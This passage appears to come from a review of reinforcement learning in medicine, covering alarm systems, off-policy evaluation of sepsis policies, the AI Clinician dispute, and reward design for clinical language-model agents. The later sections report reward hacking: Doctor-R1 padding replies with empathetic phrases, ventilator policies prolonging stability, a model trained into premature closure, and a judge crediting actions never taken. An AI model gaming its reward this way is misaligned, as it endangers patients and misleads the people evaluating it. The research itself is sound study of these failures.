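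A later prototype combines RL with fixed safety rules. *Optimizing Patient Monitoring with Reinforcement Learning Based Context-Aware Healthcare Formalism* reports a sensitivity of 99.99% and a false positive rate of 0.22%, compared with 1.85% for rules alone. In the 1,000 patient-hours above, these rates would produce 10 correct alarms and about 2 false ones, against 18 false alarms for the rules. Such accuracy would be extraordinary for predicting real deteriorations. However, the result comes from a case study with only rule-based baselines, so it does not show an advantage over a supervised risk score.

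### Flagging states that lead to death

A warning may need more than a risk score, mainly because patients respond differently to treatment. Suppose two patients each have a 40% chance of dying under usual care. The right drug would reduce the first patient's risk to 5%, but no treatment would help the second. A supervised score trained on outcomes under usual care would be 40% for both, so a clinician could not tell from it which patient treatment would help.

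Fatemi and colleagues designed their method to make this distinction. They define a dead-end as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. To find such states, they trained two networks on the same records. The first receives −1 when a patient dies and 0 otherwise, and the second receives +1 when a patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Neither discounts later rewards. If the first network's values Q_D were exact, they would have a simple meaning:

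$$-Q_D(s,a)=\text{lowest achievable probability of death after treatment }a\text{ in state }s$$

In a true dead-end this equals 1 for every treatment. The second network's value, Q_R, is the highest achievable probability of recovery. Since every case ends in death or recovery, exact values would satisfy Q_R = 1 + Q_D, and the second network would be redundant. In practice both networks make errors, so the system raises a flag only when they agree.

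The actions are 25 combinations of doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. To judge a state, the researchers took the median value over all 25, because the best value is often an overestimate for a treatment that few patients received. A state gets a red flag if this median corresponds to an estimated risk of death of at least 25% and a chance of recovery of at most 75%. The thresholds for a yellow flag are 15% and 85%. Both sets of thresholds are much looser than the definition of a dead-end, which requires certainty. Using the median also makes the method more like an ordinary risk score, because the median does not estimate what the best treatment could achieve.

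The test set contained 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived. Of those who died, 32.6% stayed on a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors. That is about 92 patients who died and 13 who survived, so roughly seven in eight patients with a flag this long died. However, about two-thirds of the patients who died never had one. Two days before the end of the record, the system had flagged only 2.7% of the patients who later died, with a false positive rate of 0.2%.

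A first flag was far less conclusive. Fatemi and colleagues looked at 151 patients with enough data before and after their first red or yellow flag, and 77 of them survived. Before the flag, the survivors and the patients who died had similar organ-failure scores, but afterwards the survivors improved and the others got worse. The researchers take this as a sign that treatment could still have made a difference. It could also mean that the two groups differed in ways that were not recorded.

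The flag may partly reflect what doctors already knew. Four to eight hours before the flag appeared, vital signs worsened and doctors sharply increased fluids and blood-pressure drugs. The system's summary of the patient includes the most recent treatment, so the system could have learned that heavy treatment is a bad sign. Averaging the data over four-hour blocks can also obscure the order of events, a problem Frost and colleagues found in insulin records.

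Fatemi and colleagues correctly argue that predictions from supervised learning on immediate outcomes lack the formal meaning of their method's values. But their main results do not include a supervised risk score with its threshold set to give as many false alarms as their method. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the two RL networks warn earlier or more accurately than a simpler model would. They also did not test the method at another hospital. They warn against using a red flag as a reason to withhold treatment.

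*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) builds on the original system to make its warnings more cautious. The new system estimates the full range of possible outcomes for each treatment and judges the treatment by the average of the worst ones. It also lowers the estimates for treatments that are rare in the records. The paper reports that the new system warned 10 hours earlier on average than the original and increased detection by 20%.

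Part of this gain could come from what amounts to a lower threshold. The final reward is −1 for death and 0 otherwise, so if a treatment carries a 5% risk of death, the worst 10% of outcomes are half deaths and half recoveries, with an average of −0.5. In general, for a risk of death p and the worst fraction α of outcomes, this average is

$$-\min\left(1,\frac{p}{\alpha}\right)$$

If the estimates are exact, averaging the worst tenth multiplies every risk below 10% by ten, so the ranking of those patients does not change. Lowering the threshold on the original score would flag the same patients. The method can improve on that only if its estimates are more accurate. The informative comparison is again with a supervised score that raises the same number of false alarms.

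### When to call a patient back

Breast screening programmes make the same kind of decision over years, choosing after each mammogram when to invite the woman for the next one. The state is her estimated risk of breast cancer, the actions are intervals such as six months or two years, and the reward balances earlier detection against the burden of extra scans. Labels arrive very late because a cancer may take years to appear, and some are missing because women leave the programme before the outcome is known.

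Ahuja and colleagues (2017) approached this problem with a fixed model of how the disease develops. Chang and colleagues point out that this requires knowing the disease's dynamics in advance. Tempo, by Yala and colleagues (2022), instead uses RL to learn intervals from screening records. A separate model estimates risk from the mammograms. In replays of records from the United States, Sweden and Taiwan, Tempo detected cancers earlier than current schedules did for the same number of mammograms.

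Much of that benefit could come from knowing each woman's risk. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 women and can afford 500 mammograms a year. Each year, 2% of the 100 high-risk women and 0.2% of the other 900 develop a tumour that a mammogram would show. If tumours appear at random times and stay unnoticed until the next scan, the average delay in finding one is half the interval. Minimising the total delay for a fixed number of scans gives a simple rule, in which T is the interval and q is the yearly risk:

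$$T\propto\frac{1}{\sqrt{q}}$$

Women with ten times the risk should therefore have scans about three times as often, which here means every 9 months for the high-risk group and every 29 months for the others. Compared with scanning everyone every two years, this reduces the total delay by about 22% with the same number of mammograms. The clinic can set scan frequency in proportion to the square root of the risk predicted by a supervised model, so it doesn't need RL.

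RL could improve on this rule when risk changes over time, because each new mammogram updates the estimate and a woman whose risk is rising should come back sooner. To measure that improvement, researchers would have to give both methods the same risk estimates, because the quality of the estimates affects the results. Tempo did worse when Yala and colleagues replaced the image-based model with a less accurate one that used clinical information. A replay also has no images from the extra visits a policy would have scheduled, so researchers have to assume how much earlier a tumour would have been visible.

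## Why a good result on past records can mislead

Past records can't show what would have happened if a patient had received the drug a policy would have chosen instead of the one the clinician gave. Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate this from other patients whose clinicians happened to act as the policy would have. Researchers learned most about this method's weaknesses from policies that choose drug doses for sepsis, but some of the same weaknesses affect policies for measurement, alarms and diagnosis.

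### Counting the patients who match

The basic method is importance sampling. It gives each recorded patient a weight, which is the probability of the patient's sequence of actions under the new policy π_e, divided by its probability under the clinicians' policy π_b:

$$w_n=\prod_{t=1}^{T_n}\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad \hat V=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}w_nR_n$$

N is the number of patients, T_n is the number of steps in patient n's record, and R_n is that patient's total reward. The estimate is right on average if the probabilities assigned to the clinicians' actions are correct, the recorded state includes everything that influenced both those actions and the outcome, and the clinicians sometimes took each action the new policy would take.

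A fixed policy recommends one action in each state, so a patient's weight falls to zero if the clinician chose a different action even once. Suppose clinicians match the policy half the time at each of 10 steps. The chance of matching throughout is 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Out of 10,000 patients, about 10 match, and the estimate depends only on them, each with a weight of 1,024. If the policy's true mortality is 20%, there is an 11% chance that all ten survive and the policy appears to prevent every death. With 20 steps, there would probably be no matching patients.

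The number of matches also varies by chance. If 15 patients match and all survive, the formula gives a survival rate of 154%. Weighted importance sampling prevents this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of N. The estimate becomes steadier but somewhat biased, and it still depends on the same few patients.

Researchers can only estimate the clinicians' probabilities, and Yu and colleagues stress that the result depends critically on how accurate those estimates are. If the true probability of a match is 50% at each step but the estimate is 45%, a patient's weight after ten steps is 2.9 times what it should be.

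Another approach combines the weights with a model that predicts outcomes. Riachi and colleagues describe this "doubly robust" estimate:

$$V_{DR}(s_t)=\hat V(s_t)+\rho_t\left[r_t+\gamma V_{DR}(s_{t+1})-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The hats mark the model's predictions, and ρ_t is the ratio of the two policies' probabilities at step t. The term in brackets corrects the model's predictions using the recorded outcome. When the clinician's action differs from the one a fixed policy would choose, ρ_t is zero and the estimate relies on the model alone.

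In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tried these methods on MIMIC patients with sepsis. Of 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average had a non-zero weight under the RL policy. Those patients were not typical, as their records lasted an average of 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched every recorded action for only 167 patients.

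The model was no more reliable. Survival scored 100 points and death −100, with a discount factor of 0.95. The model estimated an average of about 70 for the RL policy, but the average would be only about 51 even if every patient survived a stay of typical length. The RL policy seemed better than the doctors with a doubly robust method, but not with a weighted method that didn't use the model.

In that weighted comparison, the best policy appeared to be never giving treatment. The only patients who match this policy are those whose doctors thought they needed no drugs, and most of them survive. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) points out that a policy could get a similar advantage by withholding drugs only from critically ill patients. Doctors almost always treat these patients, so their weights fall towards zero and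 most of the deaths drop out of the estimate. The study deliberately avoided statistical off-policy evaluation.

### Why doctors treated some patients and not others

Sicker patients receive more tests and treatment, and they are also more likely to die. If the records don't show how sick they were, a helpful treatment can look harmful, a problem called confounding.

Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records, but 200 of them look gravely ill to the doctor at the bedside. A treatment reduces mortality from 40% to 30% in these patients, and from 4% to 3% in the other 800. Doctors treat 160 of the 200 and 80 of the 800.

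| | Patients | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, in the records | 240 | 50 | 21% |
| Untreated, in the records | 760 | 45 | 6% |
| If doctors treated everyone | 1,000 | 84 | 8.4% |
| If doctors treated nobody | 1,000 | 112 | 11.2% |

In the records, treated patients die more than three times as often as untreated ones, although treating everyone would lead to 28 fewer deaths than treating nobody. Importance sampling does not correct this bias, because patients with identical records and the same treatment get identical weights. More data of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

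Gottesman and colleagues note that no statistical test can show that the records contain every confounder. Clinicians have to judge whether anything that guides their decisions is missing. Simulations allow a more direct check. *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used a simulator of sepsis treatment and hid patients' diabetes status with a probability of 25%. The true value of the new policy was −2.275, worse than the −1.799 of the policy that had generated the data. Because the researchers knew both values, they could see how far each evaluation method's estimate was from the truth.

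Sometimes the designer leaves information that is in the records out of the state. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) trained DQNs on 7,956 MIMIC patients with sepsis to choose doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. When the state left out earlier doses, the DQN recommended blood-pressure drugs at every time point. The likely reason is that these drugs become more dangerous as the total dose grows, and doctors hold back when a patient has already had a lot. An extra dose then looks safer than it is if the state doesn't show the earlier ones.

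Actions that doctors rarely took cause a different error. Suppose ten treatments each have a true survival rate of 60%, and the records contain only three patients for each. The chance that all three patients survive is 22% for any one treatment, and 91% for at least one of the ten. When that happens, a policy that picks the treatment with the best record will choose one with a recorded survival rate of 100%, although its true rate is 60%. A neural network's estimates for treatments that nobody received can be too high in the same way.

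This may explain why Gottesman and colleagues found RL policies recommending minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so minimal treatment, which had rarely been tried, looked better. One remedy is to limit the policy to actions that are reasonably common in the records. Killian and colleagues did this with batch-constrained Q-learning, which ignores the estimated values of rarer actions.

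### The dispute over the AI Clinician

The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis every four hours. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues developed it on 17,083 MIMIC admissions and tested it on 79,073 admissions to other US hospitals (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2018). Survival earned 100 points and death −100. Weighted importance sampling gave the AI Clinician an average of 84.5 and the doctors 56.9. The researchers concluded that its choices were on average reliably better than the doctors', and also found that mortality was lowest when patients received doses close to those it recommended.

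The score of 84.5 looks too high. The discount factor was 0.99 and the average MIMIC record lasted about 14 steps, so a typical survivor contributes about 87 points. An average of 84.5 would mean that only 1% or 2% of patients died, compared with the actual hospital mortality of 16.4%. Even without discounting, it would mean a mortality of about 8%. With discounting and the actual mortality, the doctors would score about 59 points, which is close to their published score.

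To keep more patients in the estimate, Komorowski and colleagues had evaluated a version of the policy that took its recommended action 99% of the time and some other action 1% of the time, so a mismatch no longer reduced a patient's weight to zero. This helps only a little, because in the earlier ten-step example the ten patients who matched throughout would still carry at least 90% of the weight on average (0.99¹⁰ is about 0.90).

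Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) challenged the result in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They pointed out that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors, and argued that the AI Clinician's score could have the same bias towards healthier patients. They also objected to the four-hour steps and to recommending blood-pressure drugs for patients with normal blood pressure.

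The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They agreed that the no-drug score describes only the healthiest patients, but said this could not explain the AI Clinician's score, because the system recommends blood-pressure drugs more often than doctors do. This shows that the AI Clinician didn't get its score simply by withholding drugs. But patients whose treatment matches a more active policy can also be unusual. To find out whether they were, researchers would need to check how ill the patients with the largest weights were.

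The developers also showed that in 513 of the 750 patient states, more than 5% of doctors' decisions had matched the recommended action. This gives some protection against recommending untried treatments, but it doesn't ensure that enough patients match over a series of decisions. If doctors choose the recommended action 5% of the time, only one patient in 8,000 will match three times in a row. The developers' model of the disease also predicted a mortality of 22.47% under the doctors' own policy, very close to the actual 22.5%. The model reproduces past care well, but its predictions for a different policy could still be wrong.

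The finding that patients did best when their doses matched the recommendations is also weak evidence. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses for an RL policy of their own, and found the lowest mortality where the gap was zero. They got much the same curve when they replaced the policy's recommendations with random doses or with no treatment. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, and most recommended doses are small, so a large gap mostly means that the patient received a lot of drugs. The developers add in their reply that their own plot averages the gap over a patient's stay. A patient who received a litre of fluid too much and later a litre too little would count as a perfect match.

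The AI Clinician's developers agreed that its four-hour steps were coarse and called them an initial compromise with the available data. They defended giving blood-pressure drugs to patients with normal blood pressure, arguing that doctors don't know when it is best to start them. They also stressed that the system was a proof of concept, far from ready for clinical use, and needed testing in trials.

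The two sides therefore agreed that the retrospective result was not enough to justify using the system. Three of the AI Clinician's five authors also helped write Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, which is meant to make learning from patient records safer. The longer 2018 paper by Gottesman's group recommends reporting how many patients effectively contribute to an estimate, staying close to what doctors already do, and having clinicians check each stage of the work.

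Lu and colleagues also found that small design choices can greatly change the policy. Using four-hour blocks instead of one-hour blocks made the DQN recommend blood-pressure drugs 40% more often. Changing only the network's random starting weights also produced quite different policies, although their estimated values were similar. Gottesman and colleagues found the same instability when they sorted patients into 100 groups and learned a treatment for each. Repeating the sorting from different random starts gave the same recommendation only 26% of the time.

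Such disagreement matters unless the treatments work equally well. Some of Lu and colleagues' policies were 5 to 7 times more likely than doctors to give blood-pressure drugs to patients with mild organ failure. These policies also rarely gave the sickest patients the high doses that doctors commonly use. The researchers concluded that earlier teams could have made slightly different, equally reasonable choices and obtained very different policies that also appeared better than doctors.

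### A simulated trial of time blocks

Clinicians take measurements and change treatments at irregular times, but most RL methods are designed for regular time steps. Researchers therefore usually divide each record into equal blocks of time and average the readings in each one, a process called temporal resampling or binning. Frost and colleagues found that 43 of the 50 studies they reviewed had resampled their data. Four-hour blocks are standard in sepsis research.

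Suppose a patient's glucose readings are averaged over four-hour blocks. The average is 7 mmol/L between 4 and 8 a.m., but glucose jumps to 14 at 8:10, and a nurse increases the insulin at 8:24. To avoid using readings taken after a decision, researchers should pair the insulin given in each block with the readings from the block before. But the 8:10 reading is in the same block as the nurse's decision, so the processed record shows normal glucose, then more insulin, then high glucose. A policy could learn from this that insulin raises glucose. Averaging can also hide danger, since a low reading of 3 and a later reading of 9 become a normal 6.

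Frost and colleagues looked for these errors in the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions. They found cases where a high glucose reading came before an increase in insulin, or a low reading before a reduction. Resampling reversed the apparent order in more than 70% of these cases, and wider blocks reversed more of them. Reversals were so common because staff usually responded quickly, after a median of 14 minutes for high readings and 8 minutes for low ones.

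To find out whether this makes policies worse, the researchers ran a trial on 30 simulated patients with type 1 diabetes in the UVA/Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies. The simulator calculates how each patient's glucose responds to insulin and food, so the researchers could run a finished policy and measure its performance directly instead of estimating it from records.

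A separate RL system, trained inside the simulator, acted as a competent but imperfect clinician. It adjusted the insulin at random intervals between 10 minutes and two hours, producing 10 million steps of training data. The researchers made four versions of this data: one with the original timing, one that treated every 10 minutes as a new decision, one with two-hour blocks and one with four-hour blocks. On each version, they trained two offline RL methods and a supervised method that imitates the recorded decisions, running each 50 times. They then tested the policies on six patients who were not in the training data.

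For the original timing, training took the length of each interval into account. The Q-learning target became

$$r+\gamma^{\Delta t}V(s')$$

where r is the discounted reward collected during the interval, Δt is the number of 10-minute steps until the next decision, and V(s′) is the value of the state at that point. With γ = 0.99, later rewards count for 99% of their value after a 10-minute interval and 89% after two hours.

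The retrospective scores came from fitted Q-evaluation, a standard method that trains another network on the records to predict a policy's total reward. The table compares these scores with the policies' true performance when decisions came at irregular times.

| Training data | True performance of the RL policies | Retrospective score |
|---|---|---|
| Original timing | Both better than the simulated clinician | Fairly accurate |
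| Every 10 minutes | One slightly better, the other no better | Fairly accurate |
| Two-hour blocks | No better than the simulated clinician | Much too high |
| Four-hour blocks | Both worse than the simulated clinician | Much too high |

Policies trained on four-hour blocks performed up to 60% worse than those trained on the original timing. The retrospective scores did not show this. They predicted that policies trained on two- or four-hour blocks would achieve 1.5 to 3 times the simulated clinician's performance, but these policies only matched the clinician or did worse. The policy and the evaluation network had learned from the same distorted records, so the evaluation network overestimated the same actions that the policy had wrongly learned to favour.

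The policies also differed in safety. A simulation normally lasted 48 hours but ended early if glucose fell below 0.6 or rose above 33.3 mmol/L, both extremely dangerous levels. Only the RL policies trained on the original timing consistently did better than the simulated clinician on both time in the healthy glucose range and number of early endings. When the supervised method was trained on blocks, almost every simulation ended early.

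Splitting the data into 10-minute decisions avoided most of the distortion but created another risk. A policy trained to adjust the insulin every 10 minutes may choose a dose that would be harmful if it continued for two hours.

Frost and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator is simpler than a hospital and that the time between decisions did not depend on the patient's condition. Real staff act sooner when a patient gets worse. The simulated clinician also based its decisions only on information in the data, so there was no hidden confounding. The retrospective scores for the original timing may therefore be more accurate than similar scores would be for hospital records.

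### Measurement, alarms and diagnosis

Some of these problems disappear when an action can't change the disease. *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Static Feature Settings* (2023) calls this the "no direct effect" assumption. It is reasonable for most questions and blood tests. The replay reveals only the results that the policy selects, so the policy need not match the doctors' choices, and a patient with complete results can always be used in the evaluation, instead of one time in 1,024. The actions also have no treatment effect that confounding could distort.

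Missing results still make it hard to evaluate a policy, for diagnosis and for monitoring. If a policy orders three tests, and doctors ordered each one independently for half of the patients, only one patient in eight has all three results. Giving these patients a weight of eight corrects for the others, but only if the records contain the doctors' reasons for ordering the tests. Filling the gaps with average values biases the estimate, partly because it removes the unusual results that make a test worth doing. A companion paper, *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Time-varying Feature Settings* (2023), proposes letting the policy choose freely among the recorded results, blocking its requests for missing ones, and then correcting for the bias this causes. This uses more of the data than matching whole sequences of decisions.

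Replaying an alarm policy on past records can show how many recorded deteriorations it would have caught, but not how many patients an earlier warning would have saved. That depends on how patients respond to earlier treatment, so confounding can again bias the estimate. Treatment also affects which alarms seem correct. If a monitor sounds and the patient recovers because a doctor had already started antibiotics, the replay counts the alarm as false.

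A policy that learns from patient outcomes can also overuse an action if it has no other. Gottesman and colleagues trained a policy that could decide only when to put patients on a breathing tube, and it did so noticeably more often than doctors. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care but had no other way to respond. The overuse disappeared when the researchers added other treatments to its options. A monitor that can only raise alarms might raise too many for the same reason.

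Time blocks can distort monitoring records even when no drug is involved. If low blood pressure at 8:10 leads a doctor to order a blood test at 8:20, four-hour blocks can make the test order appear to come before the low blood pressure. They also make it impossible to tell whether a warning came ten minutes or three hours before a deterioration. A diagnostic system that works from a fixed set of answers doesn't have this problem, because the timing of the answers doesn't matter.

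The "no direct effect" assumption is less likely to hold when monitoring continues for hours or days, because a test result can change the treatment. Suppose an abnormal result at 8 a.m. leads a doctor to give fluids, and the noon result is normal. Under a new policy that skips the 8 a.m. test, the patient might not have received the fluids, and the noon result might have been abnormal. The replay still uses the recorded normal result, so skipping the 8 a.m. test looks safe.

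## Tests of dangerous errors and the safeguards proposed

Even a correct accuracy figure can hide dangerous mistakes, because it counts every case equally. A missed heart attack does far more harm than a needless trip to hospital.

In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a test in which Ramaswamy and colleagues gave written cases to ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service. Of the 576 cases in the main analysis, 64 were clear emergencies. The service sent only 48% of these to an emergency department, along with about 10% of the patients who didn't need one. Its accuracy was therefore about 85%, lower than the 89% it would have scored by sending nobody.

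The other language models in the analysis caught at least 94% of the emergencies, with false-alarm rates between 12% and 28%. A model that caught every emergency but had a false-alarm rate of 28% would be only 75% accurate. Yet if a missed emergency counts as much as five needless referrals, its errors would total about 143 points, compared with 218 for ChatGPT Health.

In one case, DiagAgent's diagnostic reasoning was good, but it made a dangerous omission. It failed the most heavily weighted items in Qiu and colleagues' marking criteria, which concerned emergency resuscitation and alerting a surgical team.

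### Rewards for outcomes and rewards for asking

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz studied how the choice of reward affects dangerous errors. They trained MedGemma-4B, a small medical language model from Google, on three simulated tasks: reviewing a request to refill a prescription, assessing chest or abdominal pain, and choosing the intensity of blood-thinning treatment. The model starts with an incomplete case and asks about one finding at a time. The simulator answers "present" or "absent", and the model eventually commits to an action. The reward is

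$$R=U(\mu,a)-0.03\,n$$

where μ is the patient's hidden risk, a is the final action, n is the number of questions, and U is the value the researchers assigned to that action at that level of risk. Because they had written the simulator, they could calculate the best possible policy. For chest and abdominal pain, it asks 3.9 questions on average.

Training with the outcome reward uses R alone. The dense reward adds credit for every answer that reduces uncertainty about the patient's risk:

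$$R_{\text{dense}}=R+\lambda\sum_t\left(H_{t-1}-H_t\right)$$

H_t is the entropy after question t, and λ sets the size of the credit. All test scores use R, so asking questions for their own sake doesn't improve the scores.

The terms of the dense reward cancel when summed, leaving only the uncertainty at the start minus the uncertainty at the end. GRPO adds this total to the reward for the whole dialogue, so training does not single out the useful question. In effect, the model gets extra reward for finishing a case with less uncertainty.

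| Task and training | Reward, all cases | Reward, high-risk cases | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, before RL | 0.251 | 0.160 | 2.5 |
| Diagnosis, outcome reward | 0.285 | 0.098 | 1.8 |
| Diagnosis, dense reward | 0.313 | 0.157 | 2.1 |
| Refill, before any training | 0.386 | 0.151 | 2.2 |
| Refill, supervised fine-tuning | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| Refill, then outcome reward | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |
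| Refill, then dense reward | 0.415 | 0.043 | 1.6 |

In the diagnosis task, training with the outcome reward raised the average score but also made premature closure more common. In one emergency, the best policy asks four questions and then starts emergency treatment, for a reward of 0.83, but the model trained with the outcome reward most often asked one question and admitted the patient, for a reward of 0.17. The dense reward avoided most of the loss in high-risk cases but did not improve on the untrained model.

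Only two of the 60 diagnostic test cases were high-risk, so their results are very weak evidence. The 35 moderate-risk cases provide better evidence. At least one of 12 attempts came close to the best policy's reward in 38% of moderate-risk cases with the outcome reward and 67% with the dense reward, averaged over three training runs.

In the refill task, RL started from a model that supervised fine-tuning had taught to check carefully. Training with the outcome reward raised the average reward by 0.113 but lowered the reward in high-risk cases by 0.163. Only seven of the 60 test cases were high-risk, so this fall lowered the average by only 0.019. Asking 1.5 fewer questions per case accounts for 0.045 of the overall gain, and the rest must come from final actions that scored better in the more common cases. The dense reward did not prevent the loss in high-risk cases either. It kept the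 high-risk reward at 0.205 early in training, but this advantage disappeared as training continued. These results come from a single run of each method.

The size of the credit also matters. In the blood-thinning task, a useful answer reduces entropy by about 0.33. With λ = 0.03, the credit for it is 0.01, less than the 0.03 penalty for asking, and the model asked only 1.2 questions per case. With λ = 0.2, the credit is 0.066, more than twice the penalty, so the model gains from asking even when the question has no effect on treatment, and it asked 4.1 per case. With λ = 0.1, it asked 2.7, close to the best policy's 2.8. But its average reward was slightly lower than before training, so it asked roughly the right number of questions without making better decisions.

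Murphy and Saenz also tried training question-asking and decision-making separately. In the diagnosis task, this raised the high-risk reward to 0.248 at a point in training they picked by its test score. By the end of training, the reward had fallen back to 0.158, and the model was asking five questions per case.

The dense reward would be hard to calculate outside a simulator because it requires the probability of every finding at every level of risk. Clinicians also have not validated the values in U.

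### Behaviour that the model never tries

Murphy and Saenz next tested whether RL could repair a gap left by supervised fine-tuning. When they removed every high-risk case from the diagnostic examples, the fine-tuned model did not choose emergency treatment in any sampled attempt. RL would have had no such choices to reinforce, so they tested it only on a milder version of the gap.

The milder version kept 30% of the high-risk examples, and the model chose emergency treatment in 21% of attempts. Its average reward was 0.337 over 200 test cases but −0.285 in the 14 high-risk cases. RL with the dense reward raised the high-risk average to 0.092, so the model handled the typical emergency better. However, the share of emergencies in which at least one of 12 attempts came close to the best reward fell from 100% to 14%, because RL moved the model away from a good procedure it could already follow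 and towards a shorter, mediocre one.

The difficulty is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose 1% of cases are dangerous and the policy asks the vital question in 1% of those. Training then rewards that question in

$$0.01\times0.01=0.0001$$

of episodes, or about once in 10,000. The settings in this study imply about 1,900 dialogues per training run. At that rate, a run would have an 83% chance of containing no rewarded example at all. If the policy never asks the question, the expected number of rewards is zero however long training lasts. Supervised fine-tuning can instead show the question in every dangerous case, and a developer can add more of those cases. RL is therefore least able to replace expert examples where mistakes are most dangerous.

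The reward may not favour asking the question. If asking lowers the reward by 0.03 and helps only the 1% of patients in danger, asking everyone is worthwhile only when a missed case lowers the reward by more than 3. In the emergency above, emergency treatment and admission differed in value by 0.75. With that difference and 1% of patients in danger, the policy with the highest expected reward skips the question, and better training would only make the model skip it more reliably.

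### Other rewards that miss their purpose

A system sometimes earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. Early in training, *Doctor-R1* repeated empathetic phrases that contained little information, because empathy was part of its score. Its developers responded by adding penalties that override the other scores when the model breaks a basic clinical rule.

*medR* (2026) describes a similar problem in offline RL for patients on ventilators or kidney support. When the reward included a bonus for stability, policies learned to keep patients stable without improving their condition. For example, if a stable patient earns one point per step, ten more steps on the ventilator earn ten points. *medR* instead rewards the change in the patient's condition, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). If the condition stays the same, this reward is zero when γ = 1 and slightly negative when γ is lower.

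The program that checks a model's behaviour can also be wrong. In *HealthCraft*, Dent (2026) built a simulated emergency department with 195 tasks and compared a language-model judge's verdicts with the log of the tested models' actions. The two disagreed on six safety-critical verdicts, and in five of these the judge had given credit for an action missing from the log. Training on such verdicts would reward a model for actions it never took.

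### Unequal penalties

The simplest safeguard is to give dangerous mistakes larger penalties, as the designers of a skin-cancer model did with a table of penalties. *CRS-Triage* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to sorting emergency patients by urgency. Its penalty grows with the number of levels by which the model is wrong, and is larger when the model underrates the urgency. With weights of 4 and 1, for example, the penalty would be 8 for rating a patient two levels too low and 2 for rating a patient two levels too high. The model is supervised, so this safeguard doesn't depend on RL.

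Someone has to choose how much each error counts. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test for primary care in Nigeria, uses different penalties for different health systems. The penalty for missing an emergency is 50 points where hospitals have room. It is lower where they are nearly full, and there an unnecessary emergency referral has a penalty of 8 points.

Researchers can also give a language model the weights in its instructions. Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind ChatGPT Health, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral. The share of emergencies it caught rose by about half, with no increase in needless referrals. They could not repeat this on ChatGPT Health itself because its instructions are secret. GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratio closely, while Claude Fable 5 adjusted in the right direction but not far enough. GPT-5-mini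 hardly changed when it ran with minimal reasoning.

Dent's reward in *HealthCraft* is stricter. It is the share of criteria the model meets, but a single safety violation reduces it to zero. Claude Opus 4.6 committed at least one violation in 27.5% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 34.0%, though both models have since been replaced. In training, a model that had already broken one safety rule would lose nothing by breaking another. On tasks with many steps, almost every attempt included a violation, so most groups of attempts would contain only zeros, and GRPO can't learn from a group whose rewards are all the same. Dent warns that the reward is not safe to train on as it stands.

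### Limits on average harm

A penalty lets a policy make up for harm with enough correct diagnoses. A constrained MDP keeps the two apart. It gives each action a cost c as well as a reward r, and looks for the policy with

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]\le\epsilon$$

The usual training method subtracts a weighted cost from the reward. It raises the weight when the average cost is above the limit ε and lowers it when the average cost is below ε.

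The limit applies to an average, so it can permit rare severe harm. Suppose a short delay in treatment has a harm score of 1, a preventable death has a score of 100, and the limit is an average of 0.1 per patient. Policy A delays treatment for one patient in ten. Policy B delays nobody but causes one death per 1,000 patients. Both average 0.1, so both are allowed, and the method will choose B if it makes slightly more correct diagnoses. Under B, a hospital with 50,000 patients a year would have 50 preventable deaths. Zhao (2026) makes the same objection in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* and argues that such cases may need limits on individual actions and the authority of a clinician.

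A separate limit on deaths would exclude policy B, but checking whether a policy meets such a limit takes many cases. To show with 95% confidence that a policy causes fewer than one death per 1,000 patients, researchers would need about 3,000 cases without a death.

In *GPAgentBench-2K*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested constrained RL on general practice records. The model can ask questions, examine the patient, order tests, diagnose, treat or refer to a specialist. Of the 485 test patients, 201 needed a referral. The table compares a small model before and after RL with two larger models not trained on this task.

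| Model | Correct diagnoses | Missed referrals | Needless referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before RL | 40.4% | 89.6% | 21.1% |
| The same, ordinary GRPO | 48.5% | 83.6% | 28.5% |
| The same, constrained GRPO | 52.2% | 82.1% | 26.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70.0% | 67.2% | 27.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 56.7% | 40.3% | 71.8% |

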